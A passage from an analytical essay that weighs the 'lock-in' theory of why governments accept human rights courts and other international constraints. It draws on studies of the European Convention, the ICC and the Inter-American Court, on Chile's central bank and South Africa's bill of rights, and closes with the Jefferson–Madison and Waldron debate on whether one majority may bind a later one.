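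States accepted petitions to the Commission and the Court's compulsory jurisdiction in separate declarations. Belgium and Austria each made both declarations on the same day, according to the Council of Europe's *Declarations made pursuant to former Articles 25 and 46*, and Britain accepted both in 1966. But a state could allow petitions and still refuse the Court, so Sweden's early acceptance of petitions does not show that it had dropped its objection to a court.

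The formula can account for the Scandinavian dates if those governments expected a low sovereignty cost. They had not opposed individual petition in June 1950, and a government that believes it already respects the listed rights may expect a cost close to zero. With L = 100 and e = 0.3 as before, cutting c from 4 to 0.1 lowers the entry threshold from 12 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. Even an old democracy that puts the chance of a hostile successor at 1 per cent would then join. This explanation weakens the forecast that old democracies will hold back, because they often expect to lose few cases.

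France and Italy are much harder for the lock-in argument to explain. Their communist parties were a central reason to expect them to want a court. A government that fears its successors ought to accept the court's authority quickly, because it gains nothing by calling for a constraint in 1950 if its successors can decide whether to accept it.

One possible defence is that accepting outside judges became less attractive to France after its government had taken its position. France fought a brutal war in Algeria from 1954 to 1962, and Moravcsik's argument implies that a government using extralegal methods will avoid outside judges. But France waited another twelve years after the war to ratify, and the war cannot explain Italy's behaviour. When France ratified in May 1974, the Council of Europe recorded its reservations to the articles on detention and fair trials. France accepted individual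 petition in October 1981, when the Communists, the party that French advocates of the Convention had most feared, already had ministers in a government under a Socialist president.

France's support for a mandatory court in 1950 may also have been less risky than it looked. Simpson thinks the French government wanted to please its own European federalists but was not very keen on a Convention that would cause problems for France. If it expected Britain to block the court, it could get credit for supporting one with little risk of being bound by it. Nothing in the record proves that ministers reasoned this way, but what happened over the next three decades makes it plausible.

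These dates weaken the lock-in argument but don't refute it. It explains fairly well which governments were willing to write a mandatory court into the treaty, but much less well which governments then bound themselves when they were free to choose. West Germany, Ireland, Iceland and Belgium had done both by 1955, which does support the argument. Even in these cases the motives are hard to separate, since West Germany's ratification also helped bring it back into European politics, and its government had strong reasons to reassure its neighbours.

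### Conservatives and the elected left

The historian Marco Duranti argues in *The Conservative Human Rights Revolution* (2017) that conservatives promoted the Convention partly to protect themselves from elected left-wing governments, and not only from dictators. This motive is still fear of successors, but it extends to ordinary opponents as well as the extremists in Moravcsik's account.

Some of the evidence comes from British party politics. Winston Churchill lost office to Labour in 1945 and became the leading figure in a campaign for a united Europe. Its congress at The Hague in May 1948 called for a charter of rights and a court where citizens could bring cases. Maxwell-Fyfe, who had prosecuted Nazi leaders at Nuremberg, was the most prominent of the plan's drafters. The Labour government was somewhat hostile to the campaign, known as the European Movement, which Simpson credits with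 the basic design of the Commission and the Court.

The argument over which rights to include followed party lines too. The European Movement wanted a right to property. The British government's negotiators opposed it, though partly because Britain had not included one in its own proposals at the United Nations. Stafford Cripps, Labour's Chancellor of the Exchequer, objected that the article protecting private life and the home would hinder economic planning. Bevin thought the objection foolish and refused to raise it. The Assembly protested when the governments' draft left out property, parents' choice of schooling and any guarantee of democratic institutions. The governments added all three in a separate protocol in 1952.

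Moravcsik himself reports that Christian Democrats on the Continent wanted to protect private choices about family, education and religion, and opposed any right to a redistribution of property. In Italy they had already put a constitutional court into the post-war constitution because they feared a Socialist and Communist majority. This was a clear case of lock-in against rivals who would have come to power by winning an election.

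He also points out that the Convention included only the least controversial rights, so neither side had much to complain about. Conservatives did not get a document that could stop a Labour or socialist government from carrying out its programme. Their fears help explain the quarrels over property and schools, and why an old democracy produced such energetic campaigners for a court, but they do less to explain the treaty that governments signed in November 1950.

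Simpson's history is the better guide to the optional clauses, which it attributes to Britain's bargaining power, and to Britain's signature, which it attributes to the Cold War and a wish not to be blamed. It also gives private campaigners more importance than Moravcsik does. Moravcsik calls the influence of such groups secondary or even insignificant, but he is explaining why governments took the sides they did, and the European Movement could have designed the institutions without changing any government's mind about them. The split between Belgium, France, Italy and Ireland on one side and the Scandinavian countries on the other still needs explaining, and Moravcsik makes the most systematic attempt to explain it.

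Simpson and Moravcsik also disagree about the role of the British Empire. Moravcsik finds surprisingly little about colonies in the British deliberations. Simpson, who used the Colonial Office's files, shows that in August 1950 the Colonial Secretary was still pressing to exclude individual petition. The date of Britain's acceptance, January 1966, supports Simpson, because by then Britain had dismantled most of its empire and officials believed that domestic British law would give the Court little to object to.

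The same date is hard to reconcile with the conservative account. The Conservatives returned to power in October 1951, with Maxwell-Fyfe as Home Secretary, and signed the protocol on property and schooling on the day it opened. But in thirteen years of government they accepted neither individual petition nor the Court. If they had wanted to constrain the next Labour government, they could have accepted both before losing the 1964 election. Labour accepted both just over a year after taking office. Churchill and Maxwell-Fyfe had campaigned for a court in opposition, but once they governed, their own ministers would have been the first to answer to it.

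## Tests on other courts and treaties

Moravcsik's evidence comes from one negotiation among a small group of European governments. Political scientists have since tested the lock-in argument on UN treaties, dozens of human rights organisations, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights and the International Criminal Court. The argument predicts that new democracies will accept binding enforcement more readily than other states, and that old democracies will hold back, as dictatorships do. The second prediction is the better test, because most theories can explain why new democracies would join but few can explain why old ones would stay out.

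### UN treaties

An early replication went against the lock-in argument. In *Why Commit?*, a research note from about 2002, Simmons studied the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a UN treaty that protects much the same rights as the European Convention. She scored every country with available data in each year from 1976, when the treaty came into force, to about 2000. A country scored 0 if it had neither signed nor ratified the treaty, 1 if it had signed and 2 if it had ratified. Optional commitments, such as letting individuals complain to the UN Human Rights Committee, added up to four more points.

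If the lock-in argument is right, recent and unstable democracies should have scored highest. Democracies of every kind scored higher than non-democracies, but the coefficient was 1.39 for countries that had been democratic since the First World War and only 0.38 for those that had moved in and out of democracy. (Only the relative size of these coefficients matters here.) Simmons also tried two other measures of political uncertainty: how much a country's democracy score had fluctuated since 1945, and how far it had risen in the past five years. She could not distinguish either effect from zero.

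The average score of a country's region predicted its commitment much better. This held in three of Simmons's four models of the ICCPR and for all five other UN treaties she examined, which cover economic and social rights, racial discrimination, women, children and torture. She calls this socialisation, meaning that governments follow their neighbours' view of what a respectable state signs. She found no sign that countries dependent on foreign aid or International Monetary Fund loans committed more deeply, which counts against the realist explanation.

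Simmons accepts the lock-in argument for Europe in 1950 and doubts only that it applies elsewhere. Even that doubt may be too strong, because the UN committee can only make recommendations. This puts e in the entry threshold (the share of the harm that the enforcer prevents) close to zero, so a government that fears its successor has little reason to want the treaty. Her outcome variable also measures how committed a country is in a given year, rather than its decision to join. An old democracy that ratified in 1976 counts as committed more than twenty times, while a country that became democratic in 1990 has had only ten years in which to join and be counted.

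The regional effect also has another possible explanation. Communism collapsed across Eastern Europe within a few years, so those governments had the same domestic reasons to join at the same time. This would look like imitation even if each government had ignored the others. Her controls for regime type probably account for only part of this.

The torture convention is a partial exception to Simmons's results, because the coefficient for unstable democracies (0.66) was slightly larger than the one for the oldest democracies (0.55). Left-wing governments committed more deeply to five of the six treaties, and they might have done so to bind ordinary conservative opponents who later took office. Simmons doubts this explanation because the most committed countries were Scandinavian ones where the left had governed securely for a generation.

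Her finding that countries with a British legal heritage committed less to the ICCPR (a coefficient of −0.86) matters more for the European case. Judges in a common law system make much of the law through precedent, and a treaty can conflict with those precedents. Britain's resistance in 1950 may therefore owe as much to its legal system as to the age of its democracy. But Ireland, which inherited the same legal system, held out longest for a strong Convention.

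### Measuring how far an organisation intrudes

In 2006, the political scientists Edward Mansfield and Jon Pevehouse counted the international organisations that each state joined and found that democratising states joined more of them. They argue that an outside organisation can warn others if reforms falter, so joining one makes a new government's promises easier to believe.

Hill (2016), in *Why Governments Cede Sovereignty*, objects that many of the organisations in the count could not do this. They include the International Office of Epizootics, which deals with animal diseases, and the Inter-State School of Hydraulic and Rural Engineering for Senior Technicians. A new democracy that joins many such bodies may just be ending years of isolation.

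Hafner-Burton, Mansfield and Pevehouse (2013), in *Human Rights Institutions, Sovereignty Costs and Democratization*, tried to fix this by measuring how much each institution demands of its members. They covered 57 organisations and 36 UN treaties, and followed 173 countries from 1945 to 2000. Each institution got one point for each of ten features it had, such as publishing reports on its members' conduct, being able to expel a violator, or admitting only democracies. The League of Arab States scored 2, and the UN convention on discrimination against women scored 6.

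Democratising states were no more likely than others to join a human rights institution in a given year, but they took on more demanding commitments. A state counted as democratising if it had moved up from autocracy, or from a mixed regime to democracy, within the past five years. Relative to stable autocracy, the coefficient was 0.293 for democratisation and 0.040 for stable democracy. Hafner-Burton and colleagues say that democratising states chose institutions with roughly double the sovereignty cost. That looks high, since a coefficient of 0.293 on their model's logarithmic scale implies by itself only about a third more.

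The pattern is what the lock-in argument predicts, but the measure is crude. Each of the ten features adds one point, so a court that can rule on violations counts as much as the ability to call an extra meeting. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe scores 8 without a human rights court. Hill points out that NATO and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, also count as human rights organisations in these data.

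If a state joined several institutions in the same year, Hafner-Burton and colleagues added up the institutions' scores. The total has a correlation of 0.93 with the number of organisations joined, so it is almost a count of memberships. They report nearly identical results using the average or the highest score, which reduces this concern, but neither version means much unless the ten features measure something real.

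### Accepting a court's jurisdiction

Hill's remedy is to study only the decision to accept a regional human rights court's jurisdiction, which plainly hands over authority. This also avoids a weakness in Moravcsik's test, which is that supporting a court is not the same as submitting to it.

His European sample covers 41 members of the Council of Europe from 1950 to 1998, when acceptance was still optional. His American sample covers 29 members of the Organization of American States from 1969 to 2004. These states could accept or refuse the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which applies a similar convention. For comparison, he ran the same analysis on ratification of the ICCPR, which has no court.

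Dictatorships behaved as Moravcsik expected. States in both regions fall into a democratic cluster and an autocratic one, and no government in the autocratic cluster accepted either court. Yet several of the same regimes ratified the ICCPR: Poland, Hungary and the Soviet Union under communist rule, Panama in 1977 under Omar Torrijos, and El Salvador in 1979 under a largely military junta. Dictators seem to distinguish courts from committees, which probably explains why Simmons found so little support for Moravcsik's theory in the UN treaties.

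The record in Latin America fits the argument well. Uruguay accepted the Court about seven weeks after its first elected president in twelve years took office, and Chile's first elected government after Pinochet accepted it within five months of taking office. Guatemala accepted in March 1987, while its new civilian president, Vinicio Cerezo, was struggling with a military that resisted his human rights policies. In every version of Hill's analysis of the Americas, a recent rise in a country's democracy score made acceptance more likely, and the effect was clear whenever Hill measured the rise over two years or more.

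In Europe the effect of a recent transition was much less certain, and nearly all the estimates were compatible with no effect. One difficulty is that the largest wave of European transitions came just as the Council of Europe was making the Court compulsory. A new democracy that accepted jurisdiction from 1994 onwards would soon have had to accept it anyway. Bulgaria is a better case because it accepted the Court earlier, in 1992. The former Communists had won the 1990 election, and the country accepted only after its first openly anti-communist prime minister had taken office.

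Hill's measure also has a weakness, because a government could accept the Court's jurisdiction without accepting individual petition. He treats Greece as one of the best European examples because it accepted the Court's jurisdiction in 1979, five years after military rule ended. But Greece had still not accepted individual petition in mid-November 1985, so for about six years a Greek prisoner could not complain to Strasbourg about his own government. A government that badly wanted a court to restrain a future military regime would surely have let that regime's victims bring complaints.

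The evidence is weakest for old democracies. In Europe, the probability of accepting the Court fell only slightly at the top of the democracy scale, since Denmark, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg were among the first to accept. In the Americas it fell steeply, because the United States, Canada, Jamaica, the Bahamas and Belize did not accept. Barbados took 31 years to accept and Trinidad took 22.

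But all seven of these countries have common law systems, which Simmons found to be an independent reason for reluctance. Costa Rica, the most obvious long-standing democracy in the region with a different legal heritage, joined. Hill allows for legal heritage in his model, but there are so few old democracies outside the common law group that no statistical method can separate the two explanations well.

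### The International Criminal Court

Unlike the human rights courts, the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries individuals. It can try anyone, including heads of state, for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, gives it jurisdiction over such crimes committed from July 2002 onwards on a member's territory or by a member's national. It may take a case only when the state concerned is unwilling or unable to deal with it properly. A member can leave on one year's notice.

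Simmons and Danner (2010), in *Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court*, asked why a government responsible for killings would ratify the court's statute. They followed 189 countries quarter by quarter from 1998 to 2007 and estimated how quickly different kinds of country ratified. The table gives their basic model's results as hazard ratios. A ratio of 2 means that a country that has not yet ratified is twice as likely to do so in the next quarter as one in the baseline group.

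| Type of country | Hazard ratio |
| --- | --- |
| Democracy without a recent civil war | 12.64 |
| Non-democracy with a recent civil war | 2.83 |
| Non-democracy without a recent civil war | 1 (baseline) |
| Democracy with a recent civil war | 0.37 |

The peaceful democracies ratified fastest, and Simmons and Danner think this is because they expected that none of their citizens would ever be tried by the court. Ratification by violent non-democracies is more surprising, and Simmons and Danner explain it as self-binding. Rebels will not lay down their arms if they expect the government to massacre them afterwards, and a government without trustworthy courts cannot reassure them with a promise alone. Exposing its leaders to prosecution makes the promise more believable. A democracy with a recent civil war has less need of this, because its own courts and press can hold its soldiers to account.

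Unlike lock-in, this argument treats the sovereignty cost as a benefit. In the entry threshold, c is the loss of freedom a government accepts in order to constrain somebody else. Here the government wants to lose freedom of action, because that loss persuades the rebels.

Simmons and Danner also tested the lock-in version directly. They found that among countries with a recent civil war, unstable and transitional regimes were no more likely to ratify than stable ones. If governments ratify so that the Court can punish their successors, those most at risk of losing power to a different kind of regime should be the most eager to ratify.

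This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing whether governments fear their successors, and the result counts against the lock-in argument. The test is limited, because it measures whether instability adds anything to the effect of a civil war. It therefore provides little evidence about a peaceful country whose government fears a coup. Also, a successor who rigs elections and closes newspapers would not normally be tried in The Hague.

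Governments might also join to have the Court prosecute their enemies. Uganda referred the crimes of a rebel group, the Lord's Resistance Army, to the ICC. The prosecutor answered that he would look at all crimes in northern Uganda, which implicitly included the army's. Simmons and Danner add that ongoing civil wars did not predict ratification, though they should have if governments mainly wanted help against the rebels they were then fighting.

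Chapman and Chaudoin (2013), in *Ratification Patterns and the International Criminal Court*, reached the opposite conclusion about non-democracies with weak legal systems and a history of political violence, finding that they tend to avoid the ICC. They also found that peaceful democracies are the most likely to join. They explain both findings by arguing that states choose the courts they have least to fear from.

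Simmons and Danner tried several sets of controls and other measures of accountability, and the hazard ratio for violent non-democracies stayed between about 2.5 and 3.6. One control they used every time, whether a country's nationals eventually won posts at the Court, is doubtful. Judges have to be nationals of member states, so winning a post is partly a consequence of ratifying. But they report that this control makes practically no difference to their main finding, so it probably does not explain why Chapman and Chaudoin found the opposite.

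This dispute matters little for the lock-in argument, because both studies find that peaceful democracies joined most readily, and the argument implies that those states should have held back. The finding is still compatible with the argument if they expected to lose almost nothing by joining (c close to zero), as the Scandinavian governments may have done with individual petition in the 1950s. But without a way to measure c in advance, a theory that old democracies stay out unless they would lose nothing by joining can explain whatever they do.

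Goodliffe and Hawkins, in *Dependence Networks and the International Criminal Court*, give a third answer, which is that governments respond to the states they depend on through trade, alliances and shared membership of international organisations. In monthly data from 1998 to 2004, these networks strongly affected whether and when a country signed and ratified the court's statute, and many of the usual explanations got little support. Simmons and Danner, by contrast, found that ratifications by a country's neighbours made no difference. The two results are compatible if governments watch the partners they rely on rather than the countries next door. If so, the regional effect in the UN treaties may also have had less to do with geography than it seemed.

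### Dictatorships that sign and torture

Some governments ratify treaties they are already breaking. Powell and Staton (2009), in *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations*, listed the states that tortured people in the year they ratified, and argued that neither lock-in nor costly signalling explains this well. A government that tortures has no liberal policy to lock in and can hardly be signalling good intentions.

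The strength of a country's own courts partly explains whether its government ratifies a treaty. Hill reports that Powell and Staton, and a separate study by the legal scholar Oona Hathaway, found repressive governments less hesitant to ratify where domestic courts are weak. If no court at home or abroad will apply the treaty, joining constrains the government very little, so even a small benefit is reason enough to join.

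Political scientists have proposed two such benefits for dictatorships that join the UN Convention against Torture. James Vreeland explains joining as a concession. A dictator who tolerates opposition parties has to give them something now and then, and a signature is easier to give than a fair election. James Hollyer and Peter Rosendorff think joining is a signal. The treaty makes it easier to punish a torturer once he has fallen from power, so a dictator who signs it and goes on torturing shows his opponents that he does not expect to fall.

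In Hollyer and Rosendorff's account, the dictator is also concerned with who will succeed him, but he joins the convention to show that he will keep power. Moravcsik's democrats join because they may lose it. A count of ratifications would not distinguish these motives. Looking separately at the optional clause that lets individuals complain to the convention's committee would help. A new democracy that wanted to restrain its successors would have a reason to accept the clause, while a dictator making a minor concession would probably leave it out.

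### Telling the motives apart

A new democracy might join a court because it fears a coup, because it wants investors to trust it, because the European Union made membership a condition of entry, or because its neighbours have all just joined. Hafner-Burton and colleagues concede that they "cannot directly observe hand tying, signaling processes, or inducements", and that they expect the same behaviour from all three. Hill treats lock-in and signalling as a single hypothesis throughout. His results are good evidence that democratic transitions lead governments to accept courts, but they do not show why.

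Statistical controls help only a little. Hafner-Burton and colleagues found that countries receiving more foreign aid took on more demanding commitments. Controlling for aid reduced the coefficient for democratisation from 0.293 to 0.224, though the sample also shrank by more than a third. Their main result held when they dropped EU members, but this check probably kept the ex-communist candidates, over which the EU had most leverage, because they joined only from 2004, after the data end. Hill cites a finding by the political scientist Erik Voeten that governments hoping to join the EU appointed more activist judges to the Strasbourg court, which looks more like an attempt to impress the EU than fear of a domestic rival.

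The motives do come apart if one looks at when governments join and at which clauses they prefer.

| Motive | When the government should join | Clauses it should prefer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lock-in | When a hostile successor looks more likely | Ones that last, even if nobody abroad notices them |
| Signalling | When it most needs to be trusted | Conspicuous ones that bind it at once |
| Aid or entry conditions | When a donor or a club makes an offer | The ones the offer names, and no others |
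| Imitation | Soon after the states it looks to | The same ones that those states accepted |

Timing is limited evidence of a government's motive. Uruguay's seven weeks would suit a president who wanted to reassure the public at the start of his term, but also one who feared the army, because a coup can come at any time. Timing is more informative where the feared successor has to win an election. A government that wants to bind the opposition can wait until the polls turn against it, or even until its last weeks, when the commitment will hardly restrict its own actions, whereas one that wants to attract investors would be foolish to wait so long.

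A study could compare governments that were likely to lose office with governments that were safe, as Pettersson-Lidbom did for Swedish municipal debt. The studies of courts and treaties described here mostly use the age or instability of a country's democracy instead. These measures give some information about q, the probability of a hostile successor, but they don't identify the rival or show that the government feared him.

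Clauses that restrict a successor more than the government that signs are the most revealing about motive. Suppose a new democracy could choose between two versions of a court's jurisdiction, one that starts today and lapses in five years, and one that starts in five years and never lapses. A government that expects to leave office in three years and wants to constrain its rivals should choose the delayed version, unless it thinks the danger will have passed before that version starts. A government that wants to show its own good faith should choose the immediate one.

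The notice a treaty requires for withdrawal is a similar test. Requiring five years' notice instead of six months would greatly constrain a successor who wants to leave, but not a government that means to stay. Britain, which had no wish to bind its successors, asked for the six months' notice in the European Convention. It would be useful to know what notice the French and Italians would have preferred.

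Article 124 of the Rome Statute lets a new member refuse the ICC's jurisdiction over war crimes for its first seven years. Few elected governments last that long, so the clause suits a government that wants to bind its successors while protecting its own soldiers. Yet Simmons and Danner report that by 2010 only France and Colombia had used it.

Governments may have avoided the clause because using it looks bad, or because they feared that a hostile successor might take office within the seven years and be exempt too. Even so, nearly all the members passed up a chance to leave the constraint to later governments. That fits a wish to be believed, or an expectation that they would not commit war crimes at all, better than it fits a plan to constrain a rival.

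## Which rivals are constrained, and when that is legitimate

Outgoing governments often show their fear of successors more plainly than new democracies do when joining a human rights court. Chile's military rulers made the central bank independent in their last months in power. South Africa's white government rejected a bill of rights for decades, then embraced one when it saw that majority rule was coming. Neither government was trying to save democracy. In *Locking in Democracy*, the legal scholar Ginsburg points out that even a dictator's supporters discount his promises by the chance that a coup or revolution will remove him. A dictator can therefore also gain from a commitment that would outlast him.

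| Who imposes the constraint | Whom they fear | Example | What holds the successor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New democrats | Would-be autocrats | European Convention, 1950 | Foreign judges and the opposition at home |
| Parties unsure of the next election | Each other | South Korea's constitutional court, 1988 | Domestic judges |
| A ruling minority | The coming majority | South Africa's bill of rights, 1993 | Domestic judges and a hard amendment rule |
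| Outgoing autocrats | Elected governments | Chile's central bank, 1989 | Officials whom ministers cannot instruct |
| Economic reformers | Protectionists or high spenders | Mexico in NAFTA, Italy in monetary union | Foreign retaliation, or a central bank abroad |
| Autocrats in power | Liberals | The Holy Alliance | Other autocrats' money and troops |

Ginsburg describes three ways in which an international commitment can constrain a later government. It can produce information. The International Whaling Commission's reports on catches, for example, show environmentalists whether their government has kept its word. It can penalize a breach, as when the World Trade Organization lets injured countries retaliate. Or it can take the decision away from the government, as Argentina did in the 1990s by tying the peso to the dollar, which left its monetary policy to American officials who had no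 reason to consider Argentine voters. The Strasbourg court works mainly through information, so it needs allies inside the state.

A treaty also binds the state rather than the government or constitution of the day, and Ginsburg counts this among its advantages over domestic devices. Thailand shows why this might matter to a new democracy. After repeated coups, it set up full constitutional review in its 1997 constitution, which the army abolished in 2006.

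### Parties that insure each other

Parties that are unsure who will win the next election can want a strong court even if they don't fear tyranny. Ginsburg treats such a court as insurance, a theory Hirschl (2004) summarises in *The Political Origins of the New Constitutionalism*. A party accepts adverse rulings when it wins in exchange for the court's protection when it loses.

The balance between the parties matters because the more often a party expects to govern, the more it must value the court's protection in opposition to want the court at all. Suppose the court leaves a party 4 units worse off when it governs. A party that expects to govern a third of the time should want the court if its protection in opposition is worth more than 2 units, while one that expects to govern nine-tenths of the time should want it only if that protection is worth more than 36.

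Three Asian transitions fit this well. In South Korea, three deadlocked parties of roughly equal strength created a fairly strong constitutional court in 1988. Mongolia's former Communists were strong in 1992 but could not dictate terms, and the country got a court of middling independence. In Taiwan, one party dominated the transition, and the court stayed weak. Hirschl reports the same pattern in southern Europe. Spain and Portugal had no dominant party after their dictatorships and quickly adopted strong constitutional review. Greece, where a single party held over 70 per cent of the seats in the assembly that wrote the constitution, adopted none. Six countries is a small sample, and rating a court "strong" or "middling" involves some judgement, but the comparison measures political uncertainty much more directly than a democracy's age does.

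Insurance of this kind looks fair because each party accepts the constraint without knowing whether it will be the one constrained or the one protected. But the insurance covers only the parties that negotiate it. In Israel in 1992, the two main electoral rivals, Likud and Labour, and a smaller left-wing party supported the same constitutional reform. Hirschl thinks they were protecting their shared secular, middle-class values from groups whose influence in parliament was growing, and he doubts that they were insuring themselves against each other.

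### Minorities that expect to lose power

Hirschl generalizes this into a theory he calls hegemonic preservation. Politicians who fear losing control of parliament move decisions to the courts. Business supports them because it wants property and trade protected from electoral politics, and senior judges gain influence. The plan works best where the public trusts the judges, the old elite largely controls their appointment, and their rulings tend to match the elite's views.

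South Africa is his most telling example. A 1958 law barred the courts from questioning any act of parliament. As late as 1984 the justice minister, H. J. Coetsee, dismissed a bill of rights as foreign to Afrikaner tradition. But in April 1986 he asked the Law Commission to study the subject, and in 1989 the Commission, which had no black members, recommended a bill of rights. President F. W. de Klerk endorsed the idea in February 1990. His party's 1993 draft covered abuses by the state but excluded claims between private persons, such as an employee's complaint against an employer, so it would have restrained the next government but not white-owned businesses.

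The African National Congress (ANC), which expected to win, also accepted the bill of rights. Hirschl suggests that it wanted to reassure investors, which would be signalling. It also had a plainer reason, since its members had lived under a government without such limits, which had banned the party and imprisoned its leaders. The bill that gave the old rulers lock-in could also protect the new ones.

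Britain did something similar in its colonies. It refused to let its own residents complain to Strasbourg until 1966, but by then it had written rights modelled on the Convention into the independence constitutions of Nigeria, Kenya and other African states. Hirschl thinks it wanted to protect white settlers, local elites and foreign investors from the new majorities. Hong Kong got its bill of rights in 1991, six years before Britain handed the territory to China. Moravcsik instead sees the colonial bills of rights as the work of new democracies trying to prevent a return to undemocratic rule. Britain promoted these rights abroad while refusing to accept the same constraints at home, which favours Hirschl's account of its motives, though local politicians may well have had the motives Moravcsik describes.

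The theory fits less well where the constitutional text leaves out the old elite's economic interests. A blogger's *Book Review* of Hirschl's later book points out that Canada's Charter of Rights does not strongly protect property. Hirschl explains the Charter mainly as a response to the threat of Quebec's secession and to changes in Canada's population. That explanation is plausible, but a theory that allows for so many kinds of threat is hard to refute.

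### Chile's generals and the central bank

Augusto Pinochet's government, which had run Chile since 1973, lost a plebiscite on his rule in October 1988 and had to hold a free election in December 1989. Between the two votes, politicians and economists discussed how to keep the government's economic policies in place after it left. According to Country Studies' *The Central Bank and Monetary Policy*, the crucial question was how to take the central bank's decisions out of day-to-day politics. A 1989 law addressed this by making the bank autonomous.

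*Holding Democracy Hostage* (Boylan 1998) argues that authoritarian elites make the central bank independent when they know the regime is about to change and fear a populist future. An elected government that wants to pay for higher spending by printing money cannot do so if it does not control the bank. Unlike a court, which has to persuade somebody to carry out its rulings, a central bank sets interest rates itself.

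Lock-in predicts this timing, but signalling does not. The generals kept control of monetary policy for sixteen years and gave it up when they had almost no time left to use it. By then their sovereignty cost, c in the entry-threshold formula, had fallen nearly to zero. If c is 0.1 instead of 4, the threshold for the "less dangerous rival" drops from 40 per cent to under 2 per cent. An outgoing government therefore has reason to constrain even quite moderate opponents.

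Boylan also compares Chile with Mexico, where the ruling party faced a vaguer threat and reformed the central bank in 1993. The chapter titles of Boylan's *Defusing Democracy* (2001) describe Chile's response as "ironclad" and Mexico's as "ambivalent". Two countries can't settle much, but the comparison bears on whether governments that feel more threatened by a particular rival bind that rival more tightly.

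### Reformers in Mexico and Italy

Mexico's ruling party relied on more than the bank. NAFTA, the country's trade agreement with the United States and Canada, came into force in January 1994, and later that year the party gave the Supreme Court more power and autonomy. Hirschl reads the court reform as an attempt to lock in the party's influence before its opponents could win. They won the presidency in 2000.

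NAFTA constrained later Mexican governments mainly by making protectionism expensive. A government that raised tariffs would have exposed Mexican exporters to retaliation, and foreign investors could take it to arbitration outside Mexican courts. Any member could leave on six months' notice, so the law did little to keep Mexico in. Exporters did more to keep it in, because each year of open trade gave more of them a business to lose. Hirschl quotes the political scientist Miles Kahler's view that the agreement's precise wording was part of a strategy to bind successors. A protectionist government could easily have reinterpreted a vague promise of openness.

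Italy's reformers spoke openly of a *vincolo esterno*, or external constraint. The phrase is most associated with Guido Carli, a former governor of the Bank of Italy who helped negotiate the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 as treasury minister. He doubted that Italian parties would ever control inflation and public spending on their own. The treaty created a European central bank, forbade it to lend directly to governments and limited their deficits to 3 per cent of national income. Italian politicians could no longer devalue or print money, but they could still borrow. Italy's public debt is larger today, relative to its economy, than when Carli signed the treaty.

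Moravcsik notes that France and Italy, both with weak currencies, were among the strongest supporters of deeper monetary cooperation. In Italy it helped that voters liked the idea of "Europe" for its own sake, and that governments saw monetary cooperation as tied to trade and agriculture. A party that attacked the constraint would have seemed to be attacking those too. Carli also wanted to constrain more than a rival party. He distrusted the whole political class, including the coalition he served in, which makes Italy's case closer to self-binding than Chile's or South Africa's.

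### Autocrats who protect one another

In 1820 Austria, Prussia and Russia, the core of the Holy Alliance, declared at Troppau that a state which changed its government by revolution would lose its place in the European alliance. They promised to bring it back, by force if necessary. The next year an Austrian army ended constitutional government in Naples. A king who feared his own liberals could therefore count on foreign troops.

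Some regional organisations now help authoritarian governments stay in power. *Five Questions on How Dictators' Clubs are Defending Autocracy* (Debre, 2025) describes organisations whose authoritarian members endorse one another's flawed elections, send money and deflect criticism from abroad. The Gulf Cooperation Council sent aid and troops to Bahrain during the protests of 2011. Democracy Without Borders reports that the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a Russian-led alliance, sent troops to help Kazakhstan's government suppress protests in 2022. Debre finds that membership of a highly autocratic club such as the Gulf Cooperation Council raises a regime's chances of survival more than sixfold. Gulf monarchies also have oil money, so it is hard to know how much of the increase is due to membership. Sutton (2025), in a review of Debre's book *The Dictators' Club*, describes its case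 studies of how the clubs work as exploratory.

These clubs show that autocrats cooperate against liberals, but they only loosely fit the lock-in argument. They help keep a rival out of office but do little to constrain him once he is in. Most are built on non-interference, which is nearly the opposite of external enforcement. When the human rights court of the Southern African Development Community ruled against Robert Mugabe, the Zimbabwean president, the organisation dismantled the court. The organisation did nothing to save him when his own party's military wing removed him in 2017, because the regime was safe. The Holy Alliance is a closer fit, since it threatened to reverse a change of government.

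### Whether a majority may bind a later one

Generals and white minority governments can use the same devices as democrats, so a device is not legitimate just because it works. The oldest objection is that no majority has the right to bind a later one. In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living. He estimated from mortality tables that half the adults alive on any given day would be dead in about nineteen years. Since the majority that made a law would no longer exist by then, he argued that every constitution and law should lapse after nineteen years and that no debt should run longer. He expected the reply that the living can always repeal a law they dislike, and answered that repeal is no substitute for expiry because factions, bribery and unequal representation obstruct repeal.

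Madison replied in February 1790 that the dead leave improvements as well as burdens, and that people who benefit from a war of defence can fairly inherit part of its cost. He argued that if laws lapsed on a known date, property would lose value as the date approached, and people would fight over whether to restore the old rights. He thought the living give tacit consent to a law when they leave it in force. Without an assumption like this, he added, even majority rule has no basis, because nobody born later agreed to it.

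In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the philosopher Jeremy Waldron rejects a comparison that modern defenders of entrenchment often make, between entrenching a law and handing over one's car keys before drinking at a party. The drinker knows that his judgment will be impaired, whereas citizens who disagree about what free speech or equality requires are all reasoning soberly, and the later majority may have thought about it harder than the earlier one. Waldron imagines a woman who settles on a religious faith after long doubt, locks up her books on rival views and gives a friend the key. If her doubts return and she asks for the key, a friend who refuses is siding with her earlier judgment against her present doubts.

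Waldron's objection applies even more strongly to the lock-in argument, because a government that constrains its rivals is not guarding against its own future lapses. Hirschl similarly regards talk of a nation binding itself through a constitution as, at best, an after-the-fact justification.

The political theorist Stephen Holmes defends some constraints on different grounds in his 1988 essay *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*. A generation that forbids the next one to abolish elections takes one choice away from it but keeps all the other choices open for the generations after that. This suggests that protecting elections is legitimate and entrenching policy is not. Most of the European Convention would pass that test, while Chile's central bank, NAFTA and the euro would fail. Waldron's objection still applies, though, because people also disagree in good faith about campaign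 money, voting systems and prisoners' votes, and somebody has to decide what counts as protecting an election.

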